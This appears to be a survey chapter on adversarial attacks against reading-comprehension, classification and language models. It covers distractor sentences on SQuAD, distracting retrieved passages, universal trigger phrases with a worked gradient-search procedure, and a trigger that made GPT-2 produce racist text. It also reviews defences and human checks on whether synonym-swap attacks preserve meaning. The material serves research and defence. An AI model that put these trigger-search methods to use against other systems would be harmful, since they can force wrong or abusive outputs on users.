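Most of the added sentences were grammatical and did not answer the question. Jia and Liang checked 100 that had fooled the BiDAF ensemble and found seven small grammatical errors and one sentence that could be read as answering the question, because "Islamic" had replaced "Muslim". AddAny has no step to prevent contradictions, but they found none in 100 of its successful attacks because the added words were gibberish.

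### Where the models went wrong

In 96.6% of the failures under AddSent, the model picked its answer from the added sentence. The BiDAF models also gave some very long answers. They predict the first and last words of an answer separately, so they can pick the last word from the added sentence while keeping the original first word, and the answer then includes everything in between.

Models were more likely to stay correct when the question repeated a phrase from the passage. The question shared four consecutive words with the original passage in 41.5% of the cases where the BiDAF ensemble stayed correct, compared with 21.0% of those where it failed. This suggests that the successes also depended partly on matching words, since the real sentence sometimes matched the question better than the fake one.

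That ensemble was also fooled less often on short questions. Questions of eight words or fewer made up 32.7% of its successes and 11.8% of its failures. AddSent always changes at least one word of the question when it creates the misleading sentence, and if the question is short, that change may remove most of the resemblance between the two.

Models sometimes failed even when the added sentence was barely misleading. For the question "How does Kenya curb corruption?", the added sentence was "Tanzania is curbing corruption", and the model answered "corruption".

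A sentence that AddSent chose to fool one model was more likely than a randomly chosen one to fool another. The BiDAF ensemble scored 34.2 with the sentences chosen to fool it, between 37.4 and 39.1 with those chosen to fool the other three systems, and 46.9 with sentences chosen at random.

AddAny's word sequences transferred much less well. The same ensemble scored 2.7 with sequences generated against it and between 46.4 and 60.9 with sequences generated against the other models. The transferred sequences still kept its score far below the ordinary 80.0, but AddAny's most extreme results depend on quirks of the particular model it queries.

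### Learning to ignore the last sentence

Jia and Liang then trained a BiDAF model on SQuAD together with altered copies of the training passages. They added the raw sentences from the first three steps, because paying crowd workers to correct a sentence for every training question would have cost too much. The retrained model scored 70.4 under AddSent, up from 34.8, and lost less than a point on ordinary questions.

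They next made two superficial changes to the attack. They moved the misleading sentence from the end of the passage to the beginning, and they chose a new fake answer for each answer type, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean". The retrained model scored 39.2, hardly better than the 34.3 of a model trained only on unaltered passages. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the few fake answers used in its training.

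Wang and Bansal (2018) removed both shortcuts in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*. Their version, AddSentDiverse, puts the misleading sentence at a random place in the passage and draws the fake answer from all the SQuAD training answers of the same type. They trained a stronger model related to BiDAF, and altered passages made up a fifth of its training data. The table gives its F1 for each position of the misleading sentence.

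| Training data | No added sentence | End | Beginning | Random place | Beginning, new fake answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.65 | 42.45 | 41.46 | 40.48 | 41.96 |
| With AddSent passages | 83.76 | 79.55 | 51.96 | 59.03 | 46.85 |
| With AddSentDiverse passages | 83.49 | 76.95 | 77.45 | 76.02 | 77.06 |

Varying the position of the misleading sentence accounted for most of the improvement. A model trained with the sentence always at the beginning scored 79.81 when it appeared there in the test and 60.22 when it appeared at the end. Varying the fake answers mattered less. A model trained without that variation scored about four points lower when the fake answers changed in the test.

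Wang and Bansal also gave the model information about which words in the passage had synonyms or antonyms in the question, according to WordNet. With ordinary training, this raised the AddSent score only from 42.45 to 44.60, because training on SQuAD did little to make the model use this information. With varied adversarial training, the score reached 78.91. Most of the remaining errors were on questions the model also got wrong without the added sentence, and only a third of the wrong answers came from that sentence.

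The tests still used sentences built by AddSent's rules, so these figures show resistance to only one family of misleading sentences. They don't measure how the model would perform against AddAny or against sentences a person wrote to mislead it.

### Is an added sentence a fair test?

An encyclopaedia article about ABC would not end a paragraph with a remark about an NBC division of Central Park. Training on normal paragraphs does not prepare a model for such a sentence, so one could argue that its failure shows little about its reading comprehension.

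*Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, by Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), offers some support for this objection. They trained models a little further on a few examples from a difficult test set, then tested them on that set and on ordinary text. If a model recovers on the difficult set and stays accurate on ordinary text, the original training data probably lacked variety. If it doesn't recover, the model probably has a weakness. If it gets worse on ordinary text, the two sets conflict in some way, and the difficult set may test something narrow.

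Further training on 400 AddSent examples closed more than 60% of the gap for BiDAF but lowered its score on ordinary questions by about 7%. Liu and colleagues think the model probably exploited the position of the misleading sentence, which always came last. This would lower its score on ordinary paragraphs whose last sentence contains the answer. By contrast, further training on misspelled sentence pairs barely helped the models they tested.

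The misleading sentence's fixed position at the end explains why models recover so easily, but not why they fail. Before adversarial training, Wang and Bansal's model scored between 40 and 43 wherever the sentence was placed. Jia and Liang call their choice of the end somewhat arbitrary. They avoided the beginning to keep the first sentence as the topic sentence, and the middle because an inserted sentence might separate a pronoun from the name it refers to.

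A sequel to SQuAD shows the same weakness without any added text. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) had crowd workers write more than 50,000 questions that the paragraph doesn't answer. Each had to be relevant and have a plausible wrong answer in the paragraph. One paragraph mentions an unnamed 1937 treaty on whaling and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. For the question "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?", the plausible wrong answer is "Bald Eagle Protection Act". The workers wrote questions that almost match a sentence already in the paragraph, while AddSent creates a similar near match by adding a sentence.

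The new collection, SQuAD 2.0, mixes these unanswerable questions with answerable ones and gives a system credit for declining to answer the unanswerable ones. The best system scored 66.3, compared with 89.5 for people and 48.9 for a program that never answers. The same design scored 85.8 on the original SQuAD. When systems and people gave wrong answers to unanswerable questions, about half of those answers were the plausible ones that the question writers had marked.

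These systems had trained on unanswerable questions, so unfamiliarity can't explain their errors. Rajpurkar and colleagues also tried unanswerable questions generated by rules like those in AddSent's first step. After training on these, the best system scored 89.6 on the development data, compared with 67.6 for the questions people had written. Models learn to spot mechanical swaps of names or antonyms, but the near-misses that people write are more varied. For example, a question may ask who discovered a bacterium when the paragraph says only that it caused the Black Death.

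The objection is stronger against AddAny, because a simple check for improbable wording might catch its gibberish. For AddSent, it mainly limits the conclusions we can draw from the exact scores and from successful retraining.

### BERT and later defences

BERT narrowed the gap without any special training. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2019) report in *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* that it scored 91.4 on ordinary SQuAD questions, 71.1 under AddOneSent and 61.0 under AddSent. The best of the sixteen earlier models had scored 56.0 and 46.6 under these attacks. BERT did about as well as people on ordinary questions but scored 18 points below them under AddOneSent.

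Yang and colleagues then trained BERT on small changes to its word embeddings, using the gradient to choose changes that raised the loss. This raised the AddSent score only to 63.5, and they attribute most of the gain to better reading of ordinary passages. The gain was probably small because this training teaches a model to keep its answer when the input changes slightly, whereas models fail on AddSent when they ignore a small difference between the question and the added sentence.

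*Adversarial Training for Machine Reading Comprehension with Virtual Embeddings* (2021) found a larger benefit from the same kind of training, which improved the F1 of the smaller version of RoBERTa by about 5% on both attacks. A variant designed for reading comprehension added about 1% more. The combined gain is still small compared with the drop that AddSent causes.

In *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization*, Zhou, Huang and Zhu (2019) tested whether training against misleading text makes a model worse at recognizing synonyms. They took misleading examples from AddSent and SQuAD 2.0, and made synonym examples by replacing words in the question or in the sentence containing the answer. The table shows the smaller BERT model's F1 scores.

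| Training examples | F1 on misleading examples | F1 on synonym examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48.8 | 73.1 |
| Misleading | 77.8 | 26.4 |
| Synonym | 48.8 | 79.9 |
| All three | 84.1 | 76.5 |

Training only on misleading examples made the model far worse at handling synonyms. It may have learned to avoid taking answers from any sentence whose words differ from those of the question. Training on all the examples avoided this but lowered its score on ordinary questions by 3.7 points.

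Zhou and colleagues also tried a defence that adjusts the model's answer probabilities using WordNet and another database of word relations. For a candidate answer y to a question about a passage, together written x, the new probability is

q(y | x) = p(y | x) · exp(C Σ λ f(x, y)) / Z,

where p is the model's own probability. Each f is positive if the names, adjectives or verbs in the sentence containing y agree with the question, and negative if they conflict. The weights λ and C control how much this counts, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

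In their example, New York has been the largest American city since the 1790s, Philadelphia had the most people in the 1780s, and the question is about the 1780s. Suppose the model assigns New York a probability of 0.6 and Philadelphia 0.4. If the weighted sum is −1 for New York, because the decades conflict, and +1 for Philadelphia, the unscaled values are 0.6 × e⁻¹ = 0.22 and 0.4 × e = 1.09. Scaling them to sum to 1 gives Philadelphia a probability of 0.83.

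With this correction, the BERT model trained only on misleading examples scored 66.1 on synonym examples instead of 26.4. The method depends on finding the right pairs of words to compare. Of 100 sampled errors, 71 came from problems such as missed verbs, dates split into separate words, and relations missing from the databases.

### Current language models and distracting passages

Many current systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search a collection of documents and give a language model the passages they find, along with the user's question. Some of these passages will be on the right topic but lack the answer, much like the sentences AddSent adds, although nobody put them there to mislead the model.

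Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) measured how much harm such passages do in *The Distracting Effect*. They give a language model a question and one irrelevant passage, and tell it to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage doesn't contain the answer. The distracting effect of passage p for question q is

DE(p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p).

If the model gives "NO-RESPONSE" a probability of 0.2, the distracting effect is 0.8. A model might answer from what it learned in training rather than from the passage, so the measure is used only to compare passages for the same question.

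They tested seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Falcon families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on passages from Wikipedia. The irrelevant passages that the search engine ranked highest were the most distracting. Adding a second model to improve the ranking made the irrelevant passages near the top even more distracting. A search engine looks for text that resembles the question, so the irrelevant passages it ranks highly resemble the question too, as AddSent's sentences do. Better search therefore doesn't remove the problem, though it finds more of the right passages.

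Passages that distracted one model tended to distract the others. They also lowered accuracy when the model was given a passage containing the correct answer, and more distracting passages lowered it further. This experiment is the closest modern counterpart to Jia and Liang's, and it largely addresses the complaint about unnatural text because the retrieved passages are ordinary Wikipedia prose.

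Amiraz and colleagues also had a language model write distracting passages of four kinds. One kind stays on topic without giving the answer. For "When was Abraham Lincoln born?", it gives the birth date of his son Robert. The others describe a hypothetical situation with a different answer, mention a wrong answer to deny it, or present a wrong answer as uncertain. As with AddSentDiverse, varied training examples helped. Training a model on a mixture of retrieved and written distractors improved its accuracy by up to 7.5% compared with training on ordinary search results.

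These models are smaller and older than the leading systems of 2026. *Lost in the Noise: How Reasoning Models Fail with Contextual Distractors* (2026) extends the test to models that work through a problem before answering. Its benchmark, NoisyBench, draws on eleven datasets that cover retrieval, reasoning, alignment and software tool use. It presents each problem alone, with a random document, with a random earlier conversation, and with a distractor that a language model wrote for that problem. Comparing results for the random document and the tailored distractor helps show how much of the harm comes from a misleading resemblance and how much from irrelevant text in general.

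Neither study used AddSent's own sentences, so neither gives a score to compare with BERT's 61.0. A new test on the original passages would also be hard to interpret, since they have been public since 2017 and current models may have been trained on them.

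## Trigger phrases that work on many inputs

AddAny, Jia and Liang's search for ten misleading words, starts over for every question and can take thousands of queries each time. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), Wallace, Feng and colleagues looked for a "universal trigger", a single short phrase that would fool a model on any input of a given kind. Adding one of their triggers, "zoning tapping fiennes", to the start of positive film reviews reduced a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%.

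An attacker needs access to a model's gradients to find a trigger but not to use it, so they can publish it for others to use. Triggers are also useful for studying models. If the same three words change a model's answer on hundreds of unrelated reviews, the cause is probably what the model has learned about those words. Melika Behjati and colleagues published a similar attack on text classifiers in the same year.

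### One search for a whole data set

HotFlip raises the loss on the correct label of one text. Wallace and colleagues pick a wrong label ỹ and look for the trigger t_adv that gives the lowest average loss for that label:

minimize E_{t∼T} [ L(ỹ, f(t_adv; t)) ] over t_adv.

Here t is a text from the data set T, (t_adv; t) is the trigger followed by that text, f is the victim model and L is its loss. The search estimates the average from one batch of texts at a time.

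1. It starts with a neutral trigger such as "the the the" and puts it in front of every text in the batch.
2. It computes the gradient of the loss at each trigger word's embedding and averages it over the batch.
3. It scores every word in the vocabulary as a replacement for the i-th trigger word, using HotFlip's estimate (e′ − eᵢ) · ∇L. Here eᵢ is the current word's embedding, e′ is the new word's, and ∇L is the averaged gradient at eᵢ. The lower the score, the better.
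4. It runs the model on the batch with each of the best-scoring words, usually 20, and keeps those that give the lowest loss.
5. It repeats this for the other positions and for new batches until no replacement helps.

Adding HotFlip's beam search made little difference against classifiers but helped considerably on reading comprehension.

Suppose the attacker wants three positive reviews labelled "negative", and the trigger is the single word "the", with the invented embedding (0.2, 0.1). The gradients for the three reviews are (0.9, −0.1), (0.8, −0.5) and (−0.2, 0.0), and their average is (0.5, −0.2).

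| New word | Embedding | Difference from "the" | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| harbour | (−0.6, 0.9) | (−0.8, 0.8) | −0.56 |
| plaid | (−0.8, 0.1) | (−1.0, 0.0) | −0.50 |
| window | (0.7, 0.6) | (0.5, 0.5) | +0.15 |
| comedy | (1.2, −0.4) | (1.0, −0.5) | +0.60 |

"Harbour" has the best estimate even though it would raise the loss on the third review by 0.16, because the estimated decreases on the other two reviews outweigh that increase. If the attacker then runs the model with each of the two best words, and the average loss falls from 2.3 to 1.9 with "harbour" and to 1.6 with "plaid", the search keeps "plaid".

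### Film reviews and sentence pairs

The film-review classifier was an LSTM. Wallace and colleagues barred a list of sentiment words from the triggers, since putting "amazing" in front of a negative review would prove little. For negative reviews, the search found the trigger "comedy comedy blutarsky", which reduced accuracy from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer triggers reduced accuracy more. On positive reviews, accuracy fell to 46% with a one-word trigger and to 13% with a ten-word trigger.

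They also attacked a classifier that used ELMo, which computes each word's embedding from its letters and context. For this attack, they searched for characters instead of words. One four-character nonsense word, "u^{b", reduced accuracy on positive reviews from 89.1% to 51.5%.

The second task was natural-language inference on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. Each pair is labeled entailment, contradiction or neutral, where entailment means that the second sentence (the hypothesis) follows from the first (the premise). The attack added one word to the start of the hypothesis, using the gradients of two models, ESIM and Decomposable Attention (DA). A third model, a version of DA with ELMo embeddings, served only to test whether the attack transferred.

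| Correct answer | Added word | ESIM accuracy | DA accuracy | DA with ELMo accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | none | 89.5% | 89.5% | 90.9% |
| Entailment | nobody | 0.03% | 0.15% | 0.50% |
| Entailment | championship | 0.83% | 0.06% | 0.77% |
| Neutral | none | 84.6% | 79.7% | 83.0% |
| Neutral | nobody | 0.53% | 8.5% | 13.6% |
| Contradiction | none | 86.3% | 84.8% | 85.2% |
| Contradiction | joyously | 73.3% | 70.9% | 60.7% |

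The triggers transferred almost perfectly on entailment examples, but accuracy on contradictions fell much less. Wallace and colleagues suspect that models choose "entailment" when the two sentences share many words, and a fixed trigger can't add words from each premise. Contradictions are also logically harder to undo, because a hypothesis that conflicts with the premise will usually still conflict with it after a word is added, whereas one unsupported word can stop a hypothesis from following from the premise.

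This makes the near-zero scores hard to interpret. "Nobody" in front of "a man is playing a guitar" is ungrammatical, but a reader could fairly take it as a denial. *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims* (Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein, 2020) examined the same problem on a model that checks claims against evidence. Of the 18 best one-word triggers, three for each of six label changes, eight were negations such as "nothing" and "nowhere". On supported claims that the attack tried to make the model reject, the ten best triggers reduced the F1 score from 0.938 to an average of 0.060. When the search also had to keep each claim's meaning close to the original, F1 fell only to 0.702, and only one of the 18 best triggers was a negation. Much of the original attack's strength apparently came from words that changed the claim's correct label.

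SNLI models are also so fragile that even random strings can be effective triggers. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, generated 256 random five-word strings and kept the most harmful one, which reduced ESIM's accuracy to 0% on entailment pairs and 3.45% on neutral pairs. On positive film reviews, the most harmful random string only reduced accuracy to 47.2%, while a five-word trigger found with gradients reduced it to 10.7%.

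### Planting an answer in a passage

For SQuAD, Wallace and colleagues tried to make a model give an answer they had chosen in advance for each of four question types, such as "new york" for "where" questions and "january 2014" for "when" questions. They then searched for words to put around each answer. One "where" trigger reads "; into where : new york where people where where". They put each trigger in front of the passage for every question of its type, and counted a success only if the model's answer exactly matched the planted one.

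The attack targeted a BiDAF model. Without a trigger, it gave exactly the right answer to 72.5% of "who" questions and 60.0% of "where" questions. The paper reports how often the model gave the planted answer after the attack, but not its accuracy.

| Question | Planted answer alone, BiDAF | Full trigger, BiDAF | QANet | BiDAF with ELMo | BiDAF that reads characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 0.6% | 31.6% | 14.2% | 49.7% | 20.6% |
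| Who | 13.8% | 48.3% | 21.9% | 4.2% | 15.4% |
| When | 28.6% | 44.0% | 20.8% | 31.4% | 18.0% |
| Where | 16.9% | 46.7% | 9.4% | 5.9% | 9.4% |

The triggers transferred unevenly to the other three models, and in most cases were much less effective than on the original model. Searching for triggers on two BiDAF models at once helped in several cases. For example, it raised the success rate on "where" questions from 5.9% to 30.7% for the ELMo model, but lowered it by about four points for the original model.

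The 72% success rate for "why" questions in the paper's abstract comes from the ELMo model, not the attacked model. Wallace and colleagues got it by removing words from the trigger one at a time and querying the ELMo model to find the version that worked best on it. The rate is also based on only 155 "why" questions.

### Making a language model produce abuse

The same search works on models that generate text. Wallace and colleagues used it to find a nonsensical string of six tokens that made the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, produce racist text. They judged 63 of 100 samples to be explicitly racist, and 58 when they used the same string on a version three times the size, though they acknowledge that such labels are subjective. Because this task has no original correct answer for the attack to preserve, the experiment shows what a short prefix can make a model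 produce, not that the model misread anything.

### What the triggers exposed

To find out why single words were so effective on SNLI, Wallace and colleagues measured how closely each word in the training hypotheses went with each label. Their measure was pointwise mutual information:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label)) ].

Suppose a word occurs in 1% of hypotheses and a third of all pairs are contradictions. By chance, 0.33% of pairs would be contradictions containing the word. If the actual figure is 0.9%, the ratio is 2.7 and the PMI (natural log) is about 1.

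"Nobody" had the highest PMI with contradiction of any word, and "sleeping" and "cats" were close behind. Most of the other triggers also ranked near the top for the label they produced, with exceptions such as "adoptive", which was only in the 27th percentile for "neutral". Wallace and colleagues also chose words only for their high PMI with contradiction and put them in front of entailed hypotheses. Of these, "tv" reduced DA's accuracy to 1.45% and "naked" to 3.77%. The models had learned associations that came from how people wrote the training sentences.

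Word associations explain much less on SQuAD. "Because" is the word most strongly associated with the text just before the answer to a "why" question, and the "why" trigger contains it. But the "who" trigger contains "how", which never appeared in the four words before the answer to a "who" question. Wallace and colleagues also built triggers at random from the ten words with the highest PMI. The best of 20 attempts made the model give the attacker's answer to 25.5% of "who" questions and no "why" questions.

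A better explanation is that the models picked answers by type. Wallace and colleagues cut every question down to its question word, so that "When was the battle?" became "When?". BiDAF then gave the planted answer to every "who", "when" and "where" question and to 96% of "why" questions. On full questions it did so less than half the time, so the rest of the question helped the model, though often not enough. The exact answer also mattered little, since replacing "new york" with "los angeles" and changing nothing else slightly raised the trigger's success rate on "where" questions, to 49.2%.

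### Triggers that read like English

A reader would easily notice a trigger like "zoning tapping fiennes". *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) calls such triggers "very perceptible to a human observer", and a simple program could also catch them. Song and colleagues calculated that these three words appear an average of 14 times in the training reviews, compared with 6,700 for words in ordinary reviews. *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY* (2020) describes a detector designed to catch these triggers with decoys.

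Song and colleagues answered the objection by searching for triggers among phrases that a text generator produces. Like Zhao, Dua and Singh's attack, theirs moves through a space in which a list of random numbers determines a piece of text. It puts the resulting phrase in front of a batch of reviews, computes how the loss would change with each of the numbers, and adjusts them to raise the loss. It never moves more than a set distance from its starting point, because distant points tend to give garbled text. After 1,000 steps from each of 256 starting points, it picks the phrase with the lowest value of

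m₁ + 0.05 · m₂,

where m₁ is the classifier's accuracy with the phrase in place and m₂ is the phrase's average loss per token under GPT-2, which is lower for more predictable text. On negative reviews, choosing by accuracy alone gave a phrase that left 7.68% accuracy and had a GPT-2 loss of 8.88. The combined score gave one that left 8.55% and had a loss of 6.65, so a large gain in fluency cost less than one point.

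The next table compares these phrases with triggers that Song and colleagues generated using Wallace and colleagues' method. The figures are an LSTM's accuracy on film reviews.

| Trigger length | Positive reviews, natural | Positive reviews, Wallace | Negative reviews, natural | Negative reviews, Wallace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 89.0% | 89.0% | 82.6% | 82.6% |
| 3 words | 43.0% | 18.9% | 20.0% | 9.1% |
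| 5 words | 25.9% | 10.7% | 17.1% | 5.3% |
| 8 words | 27.0% | 15.5% | 8.6% | 2.9% |

The natural triggers were weaker at every length but still caused many errors. The three-word phrase for negative reviews was "combined energy efficiency", which has nothing to do with film. The stronger phrase it was compared with was "vividly riveting soar". "Riveting" is praise, so the list of banned sentiment words must have missed it, and some of that phrase's advantage may come from changing the review's meaning.

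Crowd workers compared triggers from the two methods on their own, and judged the new ones more natural 78% of the time and the old ones 11%. When workers saw one text at a time, they rated 44% of reviews with a new trigger as natural, compared with 23% of those with an old trigger and 83% of unaltered reviews. So the new triggers are harder to spot, but a careful reader would still suspect many of them. Online grammar checkers found only slightly fewer errors in the new triggers than in the old ones.

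The triggers also transferred to other models. Those made for the LSTM reduced BERT's accuracy by 14 points on positive reviews and 51 points on negative ones.

Song and colleagues asked people whether the texts looked natural but not whether the original labels still held. This omission matters most for sentence pairs. Their trigger "he was jailed" reduced ESIM's accuracy on entailment to 0.06%. But if the premise doesn't mention jail, a hypothesis that begins "he was jailed" no longer follows from it, so the model should change its answer.

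The triggers that Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) found for film reviews in *Universal Adversarial Triggers* have the same problem. They kept Wallace and colleagues' search but allowed only common patterns of parts of speech, such as adverb, adjective, noun, and used GPT-2 to favour fluent phrases. This produced the trigger "irredeemably disgusting garbage", and they report accuracies as low as 4% on positive reviews. Anyone who reads those words at the start of a review will take them as a verdict on the film. Even "bad bad bad", which needs no search, reduced the classifier's accuracy from 91.0% to 37.8%.

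### Later uses and newer models

Researchers later used the same kind of gradient search to write useful prompts, as in *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020). These prompts can be as strange as the triggers. RoBERTa, without any training on film reviews, classified them with 91.4% accuracy when "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" followed each review, compared with 85.2% for a sensible prompt that Shin and colleagues wrote by hand. Researchers also used gradient search to test the safeguards of chat models. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2023) reviews the field that these tests belong to.

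Fixed phrases can also mislead language models that reason step by step. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) added short, irrelevant remarks to math problems. Language models generated and evaluated the remarks, so the attack needed no gradients. The researchers looked for remarks that misled DeepSeek V3, a relatively cheap model, then tried them on stronger models such as DeepSeek R1. According to The Decoder's *cat attack on reasoning model shows how important context engineering is*, a remark such as "cats sleep most of their lives" could triple the error rate. That rate may still be low if the model rarely makes mistakes. But the remark is ordinary English and can't change the answer to the problem, so this attack avoids both main objections to the earlier triggers.

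## Whether the altered texts keep their meaning

TextFooler changed BERT's classification of a film review from negative (83.9% confidence) to positive (99.8%) by replacing "hardly memorable" with "just memorable". This counts as a successful attack, but a film that is "always watchable yet just memorable" sounds better than one that is hardly memorable, so the new label may be correct.

An attack's high success rate is weak evidence of a fault in the model if the changes to the texts also changed many of the correct labels. In small studies, the developers of the word-swapping attacks found that most labels stayed the same. From 2020 on, other researchers checked the same attacks and got much worse results, partly because they asked people a different question.

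### Ratings of TextFooler and the genetic attack

Morris and colleagues found the "just memorable" example when they re-tested TextFooler and the genetic attack, which both replace words with their neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings. They set out four constraints for the output: meaning, grammar, overlap and non-suspicion. Overlap limits how many characters may change, and the Shakespeare line with "5umm3r's" breaks it. They left overlap out of the study because a program can measure it. TextFooler's output broke the other three. It changed the meaning of one review by turning a "romantic ride" into a "sappy motorbike". In another, it changed "grating" to "grates", leaving the ungrammatical phrase "A grates, lanky flick". In a third, it replaced "great" in "great character interaction" with "gargantuan", which would make most readers suspicious.

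For each attack and dataset, crowd workers judged whether the changes in 100 successful examples preserved the original meaning. Ten workers rated each example from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the study's threshold for preserved meaning was an average of 4. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70.

People's judgments of whether an altered text keeps its meaning depend heavily on how the question is worded. Earlier studies asked how similar the original and altered texts were, and people tend to call two texts similar if they differ by only a few words, even when those words reverse the meaning. Judging whether a change preserves meaning is also hard. On a typical example, only about five of the ten workers chose the same answer.

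A grammar checker called LanguageTool found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. Many were errors that people rarely make. Across 3,115 pairs of texts, "a" appeared before a plural 20 times in the originals and 294 times in the altered versions. The number of phrases such as "can't compares" rose from 25 to 328.

Morris and colleagues tested whether people could spot altered text by showing workers a mixture of original and altered sentences from short film reviews and asking which ones a computer had changed. The workers were right 69.2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They caught 57% of the altered sentences.

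### Raising the thresholds

TextFooler sets minimum similarities for words and for sentences. Its paper gives 0.7 as the minimum for words, but Morris and colleagues describe it as 0.5. They set new minimums from people's answers:

1. They showed people pairs of words and asked whether replacing one with the other would generally preserve a sentence's meaning. From the answers, they chose 0.9 as the minimum similarity between words.
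2. With that in place, they generated altered texts at five minimum sentence similarities, from 0.95 to 0.99, and had people rate 100 texts at each. At 0.98, people agreed on average that the meaning had survived.
3. They added LanguageTool, which rejects any swap that introduces an error it can detect.

TFAdjusted is a modified version of TextFooler that keeps its search method. The target in every test was a BERT model trained separately for each dataset. MNLI, like SNLI, is a collection of sentence pairs.

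| | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Success rate, TFAdjusted | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| Meaning rating, TextFooler | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 | not rated | not rated |
| Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 | not rated | not rated |

The attacks' success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points on every dataset. Workers' accuracy at spotting the altered sentences also fell, from 69.2% to 58.8%.

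To find out which constraint made the difference, Morris and colleagues removed them from TFAdjusted one at a time.

| Constraint removed | IMDB | Yelp | MR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| Word similarity | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% |
| Sentence similarity | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% |
| Grammar check | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% |

The limit on word similarity had most of the effect, and the grammar check had almost none. Without the word limit, requiring a sentence similarity of 0.98 did not hinder attacks on IMDB at all, probably because changing one word barely moves the vector for a long review, even if the word is important.

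Valid swaps may fool BERT more often than the 5% to 15% in these results. The thresholds are set where the average rating is high enough, so they also reject good swaps that score lower. TextFooler's greedy search also misses combinations that would work. With the new constraints on MR, the genetic attack's search succeeded 12.0% of the time, compared with 10.6% for the greedy search. With TextFooler's looser constraints, the rates were 95.0% and 91.1%. The genetic search needed over 40 times as many queries in both cases.

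Some of the remaining failures are hard to attribute to a change in meaning. BERT classified "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but classified it as positive when "film" was changed to "films". The new sentence is slightly odd, but readers would still take it as a negative review.

Morris and colleagues also tried both kinds of altered text as training data. From 9,595 film reviews, TextFooler produced 7,382 examples and TFAdjusted produced 825. The researchers added each set to the original reviews and trained BERT on the result, repeating this with five random starting points. TextFooler's examples slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews, while TFAdjusted's much smaller set slightly raised it.

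Training BERT on either set did not make it significantly harder to attack, although TextFooler's developers had reported an improvement after such training. Morris and colleagues found that robustness varied considerably between training runs, so TextFooler's developers may have trained only one model of each kind and seen a gain by chance.

### How many attacks are valid?

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) reached a harsher verdict in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. They ran TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE on BERT and had people judge single word swaps instead of whole texts. Each worker saw a short stretch of text before and after a swap, with the changed word highlighted, and rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the change preserved the meaning, where 5 meant "somewhat agree".

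| Attack | Average rating | Swaps rated above 5 | Success rate on AG's News | Success rate on Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.47 | 24% | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| PWWS | 2.70 | 13% | 65.0% | 92.2% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.55 | 7% | 79.4% | 93.5% |
| BAE | 1.85 | 3% | 14.3% | 31.5% |

BAE requires a high similarity between sentences and still had the worst ratings.

Most attacks change several words, and Hauser and colleagues call an attack valid only if every swap in it is valid. If q is the share of swaps that people accept and p(i) is the share of attacks that change i words, then

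P(valid) ≈ Σᵢ p(i) · qⁱ.

If each changed word has a 24% chance of being valid (q = 0.24), an attack that changes two words has a 5.8% chance of being valid, and one that changes four has a 0.3% chance. If half the attacks changed two words and half changed four, about 3% would be valid. Using the actual numbers of changed words and requiring an average rating of at least 5, the researchers estimate that about 4% of TextFooler's successes are valid, along with a slightly smaller share of PWWS's, under 2% of BERT-Attack's and about 1% of BAE's.

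The formula assumes that the swaps in a text are independent. Suppose people accept 48% of the swaps in half the texts, where the words have good synonyms, and none in the other half. The average is still 24%, but 11.5% of two-word attacks would be valid, twice as many as the formula gives. Hauser and colleagues think their estimate of the share of valid attacks is more likely to be too high, because a reader who accepts each change separately may reject all of them together. Nobody has tested which effect is larger, so the 96% to 99% of attacks that they call invalid is a rough figure.

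Hauser and colleagues have stronger evidence about TextFooler's similarity check, which compares each version of a text with the previous one and so lets the text drift from the original as swaps accumulate. They changed the check to compare every version with the original, then also raised its thresholds.

| Version of TextFooler | AG's News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| Same thresholds, compared with the original text | 25.0% | 49.2% |
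| Word similarity 0.7, sentence similarity 0.90 | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| Word similarity 0.8, sentence similarity 0.90 | 7.5% | 11.1% |

On AG's News, 60 percentage points of TextFooler's success rate depended on this drift in meaning. An attacker might not care whether the meaning changed, but the published rate was measured under a much looser similarity rule than the paper's thresholds suggest.

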